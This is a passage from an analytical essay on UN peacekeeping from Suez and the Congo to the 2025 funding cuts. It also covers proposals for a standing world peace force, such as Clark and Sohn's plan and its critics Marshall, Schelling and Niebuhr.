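Hammarskjöld also excluded soldiers from the five permanent members of the Security Council and from any country with a special interest in the conflict. The contingents had to be similar enough in size that the force did not depend too much on one state. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, objected to the Canadians, Danes and Norwegians because their countries belonged to NATO, but he gave way when Hammarskjöld insisted. The United Nations kept the final say over who served, but promised to take the host's views very seriously.

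The force had to be impartial. It could not try to change the military balance or impose a political settlement, and it could not take part in a country's internal conflicts.

Finally, its soldiers were never allowed to use force first. They could shoot back if attacked, including when someone tried to drive them from a position their commander had ordered them to hold.

These rules protect well against governments using the force for their own ends. Britain and France could not use it to continue their invasion, because none of their soldiers were in it. Its commander could not conquer territory for his own government, because the force could fight only if attacked. But that limit also meant it could not stop an army that drove around it, and the ban on troops from the Security Council's permanent members kept out most of the armies that could have won a serious battle. If Egypt had wanted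 to invade Israel, it could have asked the force to leave first.

The force was still useful. By day its soldiers watched the 59-kilometre Gaza line from 72 posts, each within sight of the next, and at night they patrolled on foot in groups of five to seven. They could detain people acting suspiciously within 500 metres of the line, and they handed them to the local police. Before 1956, raids from Gaza and Israeli reprisals had helped push Egypt and Israel towards war. After the force arrived, such incidents became rare and mostly minor, while Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan stayed violent. This suggests that the force helped reduce the violence, although Egypt also chose to cooperate with it and to discourage infiltration.

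### Egypt's demand in 1967

Hammarskjöld had foreseen that Egypt might change its mind. In November 1956 he negotiated with Nasser for seven hours and threatened three times to propose withdrawing the troops unless Egypt signed an agreement. In it, Egypt promised to be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the force's task. Hammarskjöld gave his interpretation of this promise in a private memorandum, which the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957) reproduces. If Egypt asked the troops to leave, the General Assembly would first consider whether they had finished their job. If they had not and Egypt expelled them anyway, it would be breaking its word.

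Even on this reading, Egypt could expel the force. The agreement would have brought delay and embarrassment, which can be valuable in a crisis, but it gave nobody the power to overrule Nasser.

On the evening of 16 May 1967, as Egyptian troops gathered in Sinai, Egypt's chief of staff asked the force's commander, the Indian general Indar Jit Rikhye, to withdraw all his troops from the border posts. Rikhye replied that he took orders only from the Secretary-General, now U Thant. U Thant told Egypt's ambassador that the force could not stand aside to let the two sides fight, and that he would treat a request for partial withdrawal as one for complete withdrawal. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967) records that Egyptian soldiers occupied one observation post on the 17th and forced Yugoslav sentries out of others on the 18th. At noon that day Egypt formally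 ended its consent, and by evening U Thant had ordered the force to leave.

Critics thought U Thant had given in too quickly, and Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, attacked the decision in the General Assembly. Hammarskjöld's memorandum, which appeared in the press that June, seemed to support the critics. JTA's *U.N. Secretary General Takes Issue with Eban on Withdrawal of U.N.E.F* reported that U Thant dismissed it as a "purely private" understanding that bound neither him nor Egypt. U Thant may also have made a tactical mistake by refusing a partial withdrawal. Nasser perhaps wanted only to clear the border posts as a show of strength, but the refusal left him to either back down in public or expel the whole force.

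On the main point, though, U Thant was probably right. He had 3,378 lightly armed men, and Egyptian troops had already moved up to the line his men were supposed to keep clear. India and Yugoslavia had decided to take their soldiers home whatever he did. Hammarskjöld's rule on self-defence would have allowed the Yugoslav sentries to resist, but they would have been fighting their host country's army. An advisory committee of seven states could have asked the Assembly to meet, but the United Nations' *UNEF I withdrawal* notes that the committee did not.

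He also asked Israel to accept the force on its side of the border. Israel had avoided agreeing to this in 1957 and now called it entirely unacceptable. If there had been posts on both sides, Egypt alone could not have removed the buffer.

Nasser closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships on 22 May, although Israel had said it would treat this as a cause for war. Israel attacked on 5 June. Fifteen United Nations soldiers who were waiting to go home died in the fighting.

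### From consent to combat in the Congo

By then the United Nations had broken some of Hammarskjöld's rules in Africa. The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within days its army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened without the Congolese government's permission, and the mining province of Katanga declared independence under Moïse Tshombe with Belgian help. The Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, and the president, Joseph Kasavubu, asked the United Nations for troops. The Security Council agreed on 14 July, and the force eventually grew to nearly 20,000 people.

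Lumumba expected the United Nations force to help him retake Katanga. Hammarskjöld refused, because his rules kept peacekeepers out of internal conflicts, and Lumumba accepted aircraft and trucks from the Soviet Union instead. In September Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba, who then declared Kasavubu dismissed. United Nations officials closed the airports and the capital's radio station to prevent fighting. The closures applied to both men, but Kasavubu could broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river, while Lumumba couldn't fly in loyal troops or address the public. An army colonel, Joseph Mobutu, then took power. Lumumba left the house where United Nations soldiers were guarding him, Mobutu's men caught him, and his enemies in Katanga murdered him in January 1961.

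Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev concluded that Hammarskjöld was working for the West. He told the General Assembly in September 1960 that a board of three, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states, should replace the Secretary-General. All three would have had to agree before acting. The complaint had some basis, since Americans held several of the top jobs around Hammarskjöld and his decisions had helped the side Washington preferred. But the board would have extended the veto from the decision to send a force to the daily management of that force. A Soviet or Western appointee could have stopped an operation in the middle of a battle. Most of the newer states backed Hammarskjöld, and the proposal failed.

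Lumumba's death led the Council to change its position on force, and on 21 February 1961 it authorised "all appropriate measures" to prevent civil war, including force as a last resort. *Peacekeepers in Combat* notes the irony that this led the United Nations to do roughly what Lumumba had wanted. A second resolution, in November, told the Secretary-General to use force if necessary to arrest and deport foreign mercenaries. United Nations troops fought Tshombe's forces in September and December 1961 and again a year later. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash during the September fighting, on his way to discuss a ceasefire with Tshombe. Dorn (2013) describes how the organisation adopted more aggressive rules of engagement and acquired an air force, which was smaller than Katanga's but eventually defeated it. The secession ended in January 1963.

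The mandate had expanded greatly in thirty months. At first, according to UN Peacekeeping, it covered the Belgian withdrawal, law and order, and technical help. It later included keeping the country united. The United Nations had good arguments for this. Katanga depended on foreign officers and mining money, and its success might have encouraged other provinces to secede. But the force had taken one side in a civil war and won. The central government consented to the operation throughout, in one form or another, while Tshombe's government was its target.

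It is hard to see what a neutral policy toward Katanga would have been. The secession, which suited Tshombe and the Belgians, survived while the peacekeepers refused to fight it and ended when they did. Hammarskjöld's rules had worked better at Suez because the peacekeepers there could stand on a line between two armies.

### Who had to pay

The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The Soviet government built on its earlier objection to Uniting for Peace, arguing that the Assembly could not charge members for operations that only the Council could order.

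In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of the Suez and Congo forces were "expenses of the Organization", which all members have to share. The following July, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court ruled by nine votes to five that they were. It reasoned that the Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace. Only the Council can take coercive action against a state, but the judges did not think either operation did this, because Egypt had agreed to the Suez force and the Congo force was not fighting a state. They also presumed that an operation is lawful if it serves one of the organisation's stated purposes.

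This made consent the legal boundary between what the Assembly could organise and what only the Council could order. But the presumption is generous, because the purposes of the United Nations include keeping the peace and promoting human rights. A court that asks only whether an operation serves those purposes will seldom find that the mandate has expanded too far.

*Decisions of international tribunals* lists the five dissenters, who included the French judge, Jules Basdevant, and the Soviet judge, Vladimir Koretsky. Their votes suggest that judges may not set aside their nationality, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because three other judges also dissented and the legal question was difficult.

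The opinion was advisory, and the two governments still did not pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. The United States threatened to apply this rule to the Soviet Union, and the Assembly held almost no formal votes during its 1964 session to avoid a confrontation. In August 1965 the United States dropped the threat and said that it too might one day refuse to pay. The large states could still weaken an operation they disliked by withholding money, even after losing both the vote and the court case.

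### Does peacekeeping reduce violence?

Governments do not send peacekeepers to wars at random, which makes it hard to measure what peacekeepers achieve. Peacekeepers sent only where peace was likely anyway would look successful even if they did nothing, while those sent to the worst places could do a lot of good and still appear to fail.

In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires in civil wars from the end of the Cold War to about 2000. She found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases, such as wars that neither side had won. She then compared ceasefires with and without peacekeepers, allowing for the difference in difficulty, and found that peacekeeping reduced the risk of another war by more than half, even on her cautious estimates. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti reached a similar result in 2008 by matching each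 war that had a United Nations mission with comparable wars that did not. But they found no evidence that missions shortened ongoing wars.

Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon later compiled monthly figures for United Nations personnel in African civil wars. In their 2013 article on civilian protection, the model predicts about 106 civilian killings a month in a conflict with no United Nations troops and fewer than two with 8,000. Their 2014 article estimated that 10,000 troops cut battle deaths by about 70%. The first result seems too large to take literally, since few missions had that many troops and the Security Council may send big missions when it expects the fighting to subside, but the direction of the effect is more believable. Unarmed observers did not have the same effect, which fits the idea that the soldiers themselves matter.

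Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård simulated the effects of different peacekeeping policies between 2001 and 2013. They estimated that if the United Nations had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two thirds less major armed conflict and 150,000 fewer deaths than in a world without peacekeeping. That is about $1.3 million per life saved, not counting the other benefits of peace. Any error in the estimates behind the simulation would carry over into these figures. In 2021 Barbara Walter, Lise Morjé Howard and Fortna reviewed the whole field and found unusually strong agreement that peacekeeping works. They argued that studies probably understate its benefit, because missions go to difficult places.

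Nearly all of this evidence concerns civil wars. In a 2004 article on interstate peacekeeping, Fortna studied ceasefires between states since the Second World War and found that peace lasted longer with peacekeepers than without. That finding rests on far fewer cases, and all of them involve states that had already stopped fighting. Nobody has shown that consent-based forces can stop an invasion, and some have clearly failed to do so. United Nations troops had been in Cyprus for ten years when Turkey invaded in 1974.

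Peacekeepers probably help most when neither side wants a war but each fears a surprise attack. They can report what is happening, separate patrols that might shoot at each other, and give a government an excuse not to retaliate, but none of this is useful to a government that has decided to attack.

### Where the missions go

The rules against capture in the field would matter much less if the great powers sent peacekeepers only where it suited them. Findings on whether they do are mixed. Gilligan and Stephen Stedman found in 2003 that the United Nations was more likely to intervene the more people had died, but less likely if the country had a large army. Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt examined international crises from 1945 to 2002 and found that the severity of a crisis explained UN involvement better than the interests of the permanent members did, although those interests also mattered.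 Szymon Stojek and Jaroslav Tir found in 2015 that civil wars were more likely to get a mission if the country traded heavily with the permanent members.

These studies can miss the most important cases, because the Council doesn't vote on missions that everybody knows are impossible. No United Nations force went to Chechnya or Tibet, for example.

Permanent members can also end a mission that the host wants. From 1992 about a thousand peacekeepers guarded Macedonia's borders in case the Yugoslav wars spread there, a rare deployment before any fighting. China vetoed the mission's renewal in February 1999, weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. China said the country was stable and no longer needed the troops.

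### A small force of volunteers

The Congo and Suez forces depended on governments to lend soldiers. Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, had wanted to recruit his own. He hoped the guard he proposed in 1948 could end the factional fighting in Jerusalem and support the truce in Palestine. He thought even a small force would command respect because the whole organisation would back it.

No government supported Lie. Ronald Sievert writes in *Creating a Rapid Reaction UN Peace Force* (Ku, Sievert and colleagues, 2023) that the United States and the Soviet Union both worried that a permanent force might act against their interests. Lie tried a legion and then a volunteer reserve, without success. In 1958 Hammarskjöld rejected even a nucleus of a standing force because a ready-made unit would often have been the wrong one. Egypt had needed ordinary soldiers under experienced officers, while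 an observer mission in Lebanon needed mostly officers and more aircraft.

Brian Urquhart, who had helped run peacekeeping for decades, revived Lie's idea in The New York Review of Books in June 1993. He admitted that he would have opposed it until recently. He changed his mind over Bosnia, because governments would not risk their soldiers in a war that didn't threaten them. He proposed an elite volunteer force, under the Council's authority and the Secretary-General's daily direction, that would arrive early and fight militias if necessary. Urquhart cited an estimate that 5,000 light infantry would cost about $380 million a year, compared with $1.4 billion for all peacekeeping in 1992.

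The genocide in Rwanda the next year became the best argument for such a force. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations troops there, said that 5,000 well-trained soldiers could have prevented much of the killing. The Council instead cut his force from about 2,500 to a few hundred. Kaysen and Rathjens thought the Council might have sent a volunteer force if it had had one, because no member's voters would have seen soldiers from their own army killed.

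Kaysen and Rathjens proposed a volunteer force of 15,000 people, of whom about 10,600 could deploy, at a cost of up to $1.5 billion a year. Carl Conetta and Charles Knight proposed 43,750, enough to keep 15,000 in the field continuously, but Kaysen and Rathjens considered this too large for governments to accept. Their own smaller force could handle only two missions at once and would need national units to relieve it after about six months. They note that Council members already decide on an operation twice, once when they vote and again when they choose what to contribute. A volunteer force would remove much of the second decision for most countries, but not for the United States, because the force would rely on American aircraft and ships for transport.

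Herro (2018) explains why none of these plans succeeded. Developing countries feared that the force would intervene in their affairs, and others doubted that it could be financially independent. Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, pointed out that rotation would put up to half of the core force out of action much of the time. Dick Leurdijk, who had worked on a Dutch plan, said the need for the Council's authorisation "just takes us full circle, back to the question of national interests". Herro also blames the campaigners, who coordinated badly and failed to win over any influential state.

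Leurdijk raises the most serious objection, which is that the permanent members would still decide where the force went, so it could not act against them or their allies. The objection applies less to Rwanda, where the permanent members had no great quarrel with each other. They mainly didn't want to send anyone, and a force of volunteers would have made that less of an obstacle.

None of this would do much about interstate violence. Urquhart said the force would not normally fight the armies of states, and Kaysen and Rathjens ruled out using it against any state with substantial military power. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had planned a force many times larger to fight such a state. A force of 15,000 is too small to rule anybody, but most invading armies could defeat it. At best it could stand on a threatened border with the host's permission, as the peacekeepers in Macedonia did, and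 make an attack more embarrassing for the attacker.

In 2023 a forum of civil society groups recommended that governments at the following year's United Nations summit create a permanent peace service, but the governments did not.

### Less money and the end of the Lebanon mission

The existing system has been shrinking. Governments approved about $5.4 billion for peacekeeping in the year to June 2026, roughly a third of the annual cost of Hegre and his colleagues' ambitious scenario. Much of the money did not arrive. In October 2025 the United Nations said it would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers, 13,000 to 14,000 out of more than 50,000 across nine missions. The main cause was that the United States, which was responsible for about a quarter of the budget, had fallen far behind on its payments. The Soviet Union and France had refused to pay for particular operations in the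 1960s, but the American shortfall forced cuts in nearly all current missions at once.

One of the nine was the force in southern Lebanon, which the Council had created in 1978 after an Israeli invasion. Both France and China have supplied troops to it, a clear departure from Hammarskjöld's rule on permanent members. But it has the same weakness as the Suez force. In June 1982 the Israeli army invaded again and drove through the force's positions. After the war of 2006, the Council enlarged the force and told it to help the Lebanese army keep the south free of other armed groups. Hezbollah, the strongest of those groups, still built up a large arsenal there.

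Israel and the United States argued that the mission had failed and should close. Its defenders replied that it never had the authority to disarm Hezbollah by force, and that its patrols and contacts with both armies had prevented many small clashes from growing. Lebanon's government asked for the troops to stay, but in August 2025 the Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate for a final time, until 31 December 2026, and gave the troops a year after that to leave.

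## A standing world force stronger than any state

Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, designed a force to defeat any invader, whereas Urquhart's volunteers could at best have embarrassed one. Clark had advised Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, during the Second World War. In 1944, according to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, Stimson sent him home to work out how to stop "the next war and all future wars." Clark published a first plan in 1950. In 1958 he and Sohn, a Harvard law professor, published *World Peace Through World Law*, which they revised in 1960 and enlarged in 1966.

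*World Peace Through World Law* is a draft of a new United Nations Charter. According to Bingham's (1959) review, it prints the 111 existing articles beside the proposed ones and adds seven annexes on subjects such as disarmament, the courts and the peace force.

*The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta's sympathetic account, describes who would give the peace force its orders. The people of the world would elect the General Assembly. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council, and no state would have a veto. All states would disarm step by step over ten years, until only the peace force had military weapons.

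The Assembly would elect fifteen people for life to a World Equity Tribunal, which would recommend settlements for political disputes. If four fifths of the Assembly accepted a recommendation, it would bind the parties, and the United Nations could enforce it with sanctions and ultimately with the peace force. Clark and Sohn chose the binding settlements that Davies had given up, so their force might have to act against a state that had attacked nobody. They also made the Charter easier to amend, so the organisation's powers could easily grow beyond the plan's original, fairly narrow task of abolishing war.

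### The rules and the dangers behind them

*Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service* (Johnstone, 2020) gives the size of the force in the 1966 edition as 200,000 to 600,000. The limits on nationality, command and bases appear in the 1960 edition. Sohn proposed the command committee in a 1963 essay, where he also suggested putting the bases on islands, including Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (Charles Burton Marshall, 1965) set out these rules to criticise them.

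| Rule | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| States disarm in stages while the force grows | A state is strong enough to defy the force, or gives up its army before anyone can protect it |
| At most 3% of the force comes from one nation | A large state captures the force through its own citizens |
| Nobody from the twelve most populous states holds a top command | A great power captures the leadership |
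| No bases in those twelve states | A great power seizes the troops and weapons on its soil |
| Main bases on easily defended islands or peninsulas | A neighbour overruns a base |
| A committee of five or seven commands, preferably all from small nations and mostly from uncommitted ones | A general makes himself ruler, or one of the Cold War blocs controls the command |

The twelve states were China, the Soviet Union, India, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Germany, Brazil, Britain, France, Japan and Italy. They had about two thirds of the world's population in 1960, but under the 3% rule they could supply at most 36% of the soldiers. Even if the force had 600,000 soldiers, only 18,000 could be American. Smaller countries would fill most of the ranks and all the top posts.

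Limits on nationality would make it very hard for Washington or Moscow to take over the force through their own citizens, but would not stop them from gaining influence through money or technology. If only American companies could build the force's radar, the United States would have leverage over it without supplying any soldiers.

Marshall objected that the rules would reverse which parts of the world were militarily capable and which were insignificant, with no evidence that this could work. He also found it odd that a force nobody could challenge needed easily defended islands. Clark and Sohn could reasonably have replied that the force would be weaker than the great powers for much of the ten-year transition, and that a state might rearm later.

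Most of the rules protect the force from the great powers, and only the command committee does much to limit the danger that the force itself poses to the world.

Nuclear weapons were a special difficulty because a state might hide a few bombs. Clark and Sohn proposed that a separate United Nations authority keep a stock of nuclear weapons, which the Assembly could release to the force if someone had used a nuclear weapon or was about to. This kept the bombs away from the force's commanders in normal times, but it left the United Nations as the one nuclear power in a disarmed world.

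### The American outline of 1962

Nikita Khrushchev proposed general and complete disarmament to the United Nations in 1959. Western governments accepted the goal, but in early 1960 the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, said a world authority would have to gain military power as states disarmed, until no state could challenge it. In September 1961, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on joint principles, which called for a peace force and an inspection body that no veto could block.

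The United States submitted a treaty outline at Geneva on 18 April 1962, according to the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962). The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published it the next month in *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). Under the outline, national forces would shrink in three stages while a United Nations Peace Force grew. At the end, states would keep only the forces they needed to keep internal order and protect their citizens, and would supply an agreed number of people to the Peace Force.

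Marshall noticed that some inspection rules would still apply to those internal forces. States would have to announce major troop movements in advance and accept observers at ports, railway centres, main roads and air bases. These rules were meant to stop a government from secretly assembling an army, but they might also require it to tell an international body before sending many troops against a rebellion.

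Some readers of Marshall's draft suggested letting states keep their arms factories and patents, provided they used them only for the world body. Marshall thought this would give states no real independence. A state that could withhold its factories could cripple the force, so a force that no state could challenge would also need to control the factories. If he was right, a body set up to command soldiers would also have to manage a substantial part of the advanced countries' industry.

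Lincoln Bloomfield (1963), in the *Foreword* to a collection of papers on international force, wrote that the American policy amounted to limited world government without the label. He suspected that Washington had proposed it without fully understanding it. The policy left open what sort of people would serve in the force, what they would do from day to day, who would command them, and whether the location of the force's bases would let a state seize it.

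The Soviet draft treaty relied on national police units at the disposal of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baratta blames the failure of the talks on the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War, along with deeper insecurity and nationalism. But the American and Soviet governments were already far apart before the missile crisis made trust harder. Each would have had to give up its means of resisting a force that the other might come to control.

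### A larger version in 2020

Lopez-Claros and colleagues revived Clark and Sohn's plan with at least twice as many soldiers. Their standing force would have between 600,000 and 1.2 million volunteers, and a reserve could bring the total to 3.6 million. They estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 for each person in the world, compared with the $234 per person that states now spend on their militaries. But states would save this money only if they disarmed, because a state that kept its army would pay for both.

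The limit for any one nation rises to 5%, and it applies separately to land, sea and air forces and to the officers of each, so a country could not fill the air force with its own pilots while staying under the overall limit. No unit of more than a hundred people could come from a single nation. The world would have between 11 and 20 military regions, each with 5% to 10% of the standing force and of its arms production, so a government that seized everything in one region would gain at most a tenth of each. The United Nations would make its own weapons, which partly answers Marshall's point about factories. The force would have no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

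The limits on nationality would lapse in an "extreme emergency", when a large state would most want its own soldiers in the force. The General Assembly could also raise the total above 3.6 million and direct member states to help find recruits.

Besides stopping attacks, the force could enforce the revised Charter, the laws made under it and, as a last resort, judgments of the International Court of Justice. A further amendment would let it protect people from mass atrocities inside their own country. It could pass freely through any nation's territory during an operation. The Assembly, or the Executive Council with the Assembly's permission, would have to authorise each operation in advance, except when the force defended itself. This is a useful check on the generals, but it would not restrain an Assembly that wanted to use the force too often.

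Lopez-Claros and colleagues reply that people who fear a stronger United Nations army largely miss the point, because governments can and should develop safeguards against misuse. This assumes that the safeguards would hold, which people who fear such an army usually doubt.

The comparison with Poland in the early 1990s is more persuasive. Poland had a fund to defend its currency, speculators knew about it, and the government never had to spend it. A large enough force might deter attacks in the same way and seldom have to fight. But the comparison leaves out the danger of domination, since nobody can use a currency fund to overthrow a government.

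### What the force is for and where it lives

Schelling's analysis in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) suggests that the use of international force can't become mainly a technical matter, though Lopez-Claros and colleagues hope it can. Schelling did not expect to find an ideal strategy for such a force, since even the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union struggled to find one for their own forces in a familiar world of competing armies.

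As Marshall summarised the central argument, a world force needs a strategy unless it is purely ceremonial. Its planners have to decide whom it may have to fight and what it would do first, and those decisions shape its organisation and training. Because the strategy would strongly influence world politics, deciding on it would become a central concern of world politics.

Suppose the planners have money for either missiles or troop transports. Missiles can threaten Moscow or Washington but cannot separate two armies in Kashmir, while transports full of infantry can occupy a small country with a long coast but are no use against a nuclear power. A great power that wanted the force to leave it alone could argue, perhaps sincerely, for more transports. After ten years of buying ships and training marines, the force could do little against that power, even under an independent commander.

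Secrecy makes this worse. Schelling noted that some contingencies were too politically sensitive for NATO to acknowledge or plan for. An international force would have the same problem with every member. Its staff would need plans for occupying American and Russian arms factories, and some of the officers drawing up those plans might be American or Russian.

Schelling suggested putting the force inside the larger industrial countries, which Clark and Sohn had ruled out. Marshall, who disliked most writing on this subject, considered this far more practical than basing the force on islands. The argument for it is that after disarmament no state would have an army ready to cross a border, so the first sign of danger would be a government taking over factories, recalling former officers and building weapons. Only countries with a lot of industry could do this quickly. A force already stationed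 near their factories and airfields could occupy them within hours. A force in Iceland or Zanzibar would have to cross an ocean and fight its way ashore while the offending state kept arming.

Clark and Sohn's worry still applies, because the host country could surround the local garrison and take its weapons. Dispersing the force would limit the loss. If 600,000 soldiers were spread evenly over twelve countries, a host that seized its garrison would capture 50,000 and still face the other 550,000. But the remaining soldiers would then have to invade from outside, which Schelling's arrangement was supposed to avoid.

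Stationing troops near a country's arms factories also threatens its freedom, because troops who can reach the factories in an hour can probably reach the parliament too. People would reasonably see them as an army of occupation, however well they behaved. A force based on an island would have to come by sea or air, which would give a government some warning and a chance to resist if the force became tyrannical. But the same delay would also protect a country that was secretly rearming.

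### An illustration: how large is large enough?

In a hypothetical world, five industrial states have disarmed but could rebuild their armies within six months. State A could raise 500,000 soldiers, B 400,000, C 250,000, D 150,000 and E 100,000, for a total of 1.4 million. Each army would grow from zero at a steady rate. The world force needs 1.5 soldiers for every opposing soldier because it has to attack on the other side's ground. Since the opposing armies grow over time, the force needs fewer soldiers the sooner it acts.

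| Force acts after | To defeat A | To defeat A and B together | To defeat all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 250,000 | 450,000 | 700,000 |
| 4 months | 500,000 | 900,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 6 months | 750,000 | 1,350,000 | 2,100,000 |

A cautious planner would assume the force acts late, and might ask for 750,000 soldiers to be sure of beating the strongest state after six months. But if A and B rearmed together, they would have 900,000 soldiers, and the force would lose. To be sure of beating both, the planner would have to ask for 1.35 million.

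That force could impose almost anything on everyone else. If C, D and E rebuilt their full armies and fought together, the force could defeat them with 750,000 soldiers and have 600,000 left over. Its advantage would be even greater if it attacked first, because the states would start with no armies. All five states would have to rearm together for nearly four months before the force could no longer beat them, and its inspectors would presumably notice long before then.

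Earlier action would allow a smaller force, so finding violations early may do more for safety than adding another half a million soldiers. If inspectors found the violation quickly and the troops moved within two months, 450,000 soldiers could defeat A and B together, which is within Clark and Sohn's limit of 600,000. A force of that size would also be less dangerous, since the five states could become strong enough to resist it by rearming together for about six weeks. This supports Schelling's preference for troops near the factories, at least if their number stays small.

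These numbers leave out allies, differences in skill and, above all, nuclear weapons. If A had hidden ten bombs, a force of 1.35 million might not dare to attack A but could still rule C, D and E. The result would be close to Roosevelt's world of heavily armed policemen, with A and the world force in that role.

### Soldiers without a country

Marshall had studied the problem for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had published the American outline. He thought Clark and Sohn misunderstood what holds an army together, and he explained why with a comparison borrowed from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. Two hearts have a similar structure, but each is much more closely tied to its own lungs than to the other heart. Armies also resemble each other, but each depends on the society behind it, so one cannot take soldiers from a hundred societies and expect them to work like a national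 army.

Supporters of an international force, including Davies, often mentioned the French Foreign Legion. Marshall replied that the Legion is thoroughly French. It has French senior officers, speaks French, goes where the French government sends it, and takes most of its foreigners from countries with a fairly similar culture. These recruits usually expect to become French citizens when their service ends. Even so, the Legion has always had trouble with desertion. In 1961 one of its parachute regiments joined a revolt by generals in Algiers against President de Gaulle, and France then disbanded the regiment.

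He also rejected the comparison with an army of occupation. Occupying soldiers may live among strangers for years, but they have a country to go back to, while a United Nations soldier would have to regard the barracks as home. Marshall warned that commanders can keep their rank but lose the power to command, since military history has many examples of units that mutinied or failed to respond.

The 2020 plan is meant to create the missing loyalty. Recruits would swear allegiance to the United Nations, could not take instructions from any government, and would learn the ethical purpose of their work. After two full enlistments, they could choose a country to live in and acquire its nationality. This resembles the Legion's promise of French citizenship, and many recruits from poor countries would find it attractive. But soldiers may be reluctant to fight against a country where they hope to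 settle, such as Canada.

Marshall was probably too confident that only a nation can produce reliable soldiers. Mercenaries have often fought well for employers they had no national tie to, and officials of international organisations regularly carry out policies that their own governments dislike. Loyalty is harder to count on when the force has to attack a soldier's own country. Limiting the share of soldiers from any one country helps, because leaving out the 3% or 5% who come from the country under attack would hardly weaken the force.

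A lack of national ties could also make a coup easier. Generals plotting one in an ordinary country need soldiers willing to point guns at their own relatives and neighbours, but soldiers in a world army would have few relatives in any particular capital. However, a general would have to persuade soldiers from dozens of countries to follow him, and they might share few interests beyond their pay.

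### A committee instead of a general

Sohn proposed that a committee command the force because he feared that soldiers would come to worship a single commander as a new Caesar. Marshall found no evidence that committees could command armies effectively, that sharing the command would prevent a seizure of power, or that people from uncommitted countries were more impartial than others. After complete disarmament, there might be no blocs left, and so no uncommitted countries. He also doubted that small nations would have enough people with the talent and experience to run the most complicated military organisation in the world.

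Ancient Rome offers a partial test of divided command. Schelling recalled in a footnote that during Hannibal's invasion, a distrustful senate had two generals command on alternate days. According to the traditional account, the consuls Varro and Paullus disagreed about whether to fight at Cannae. Varro led the army into battle on his day, and Hannibal destroyed it. But neither consul made himself ruler of Rome, which the divided command was meant to prevent.

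The committee therefore makes the force somewhat safer and probably less effective. If its members must all agree, one of them can protect an aggressor by refusing. If a majority is enough, three of the five could take control together, and they would command the only serious army on Earth. This would be harder for them than for a single general, since any of them might betray the plan.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues also give direct control to a committee of five. Its first members would leave one at a time over five years, and later members could serve no more than five years per appointment. The Executive Council could give the committee instructions, and the Assembly would have to approve its budget. These rules would make it hard for a clique to form gradually. They would work less well against a sudden seizure of power, because an assembly that stopped the soldiers' pay would need someone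 to protect it from them. National governments have police forces, reserves and sometimes rival services that can provide such protection. In a disarmed world, those governments would have only internal police against tanks and aircraft.

### Can force create a community?

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked plans for world government in his 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government." He argued that people obey laws mainly because they already belong to a community that accepts them. A government can use force against a few rebels but cannot create the community by force. He compared police power to an arm of the community's body, which cannot reassemble a body that is in pieces.

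Lehman (1958), in a review of *World Peace Through World Law*, made a similar criticism of Clark and Sohn. A parliament can pass laws after a discussion because its citizens already roughly agree on what the laws are for. Nations have no such agreement, so in his view diplomats would first have to reduce international tensions. He thought Clark and Sohn also had the order backwards on disarmament, since states arm because they distrust each other and will disarm when that distrust ends.

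Bingham expected complaints about lost sovereignty and pointed out that several of the American colonies had made the same complaints before they ratified the Constitution. Their ratification shows that governments sometimes overcome such fears, but the colonies had much more in common than the United States and the Soviet Union did. The colonies shared a language and most of their legal traditions, and had just fought a war on the same side.

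Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, gave a bolder answer to the argument, which Morgenthau had also made, that a world government needs a world community first. Critics of such schemes often warned of civil war, but Speer thought the American Civil War supported his side, because a government had used coercion to unite a country that other forces were pulling apart. He also cited opinion polls in the United States and other Western countries, where support for a world government strong enough to keep the peace ranged from a large minority to a substantial majority.

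The Civil War shows that force can hold a political union together, but the Union army came from northern states whose people largely accepted the government they were fighting for. Niebuhr did not deny that a community can use force to preserve itself. A world force would need similar support from a large group of countries whose people would keep paying and enlisting through years of war. The polls are weak evidence that such a group exists, since people can answer a poll without committing to pay or enlist. The Civil War also killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and a comparable war between great powers might involve nuclear weapons.

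Niebuhr and Lehman's argument also has a problem, because rival states may never come to trust each other while each fears a surprise attack. An armed force can sometimes make people safe enough to start cooperating, as the peacekeepers did on the Gaza line after 1956. But that force was small and had Egypt's consent. Governments would have to agree on much more before they let a force of 600,000 replace their armies.

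Ranney (2012), in *World Peace Through Law*, tries to avoid the need for a world community by asking less of states. They would abolish nuclear weapons and reduce their other arms, but would not disarm completely. They would have to submit disputes to negotiation, mediation, arbitration and finally a court, and an international force would back the system without a world legislature. The weapons states kept would make domination harder, but would also make it harder for the force to defeat the strongest states. A separate treaty, like the one on the law of the sea, could create the force without a Security Council vote. Ranney admits that people have given little thought to when and how to deploy such a force. He suggests weighted voting or a qualified majority, and leaves the choice to later negotiations.

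## International courts as judges of war and of the police

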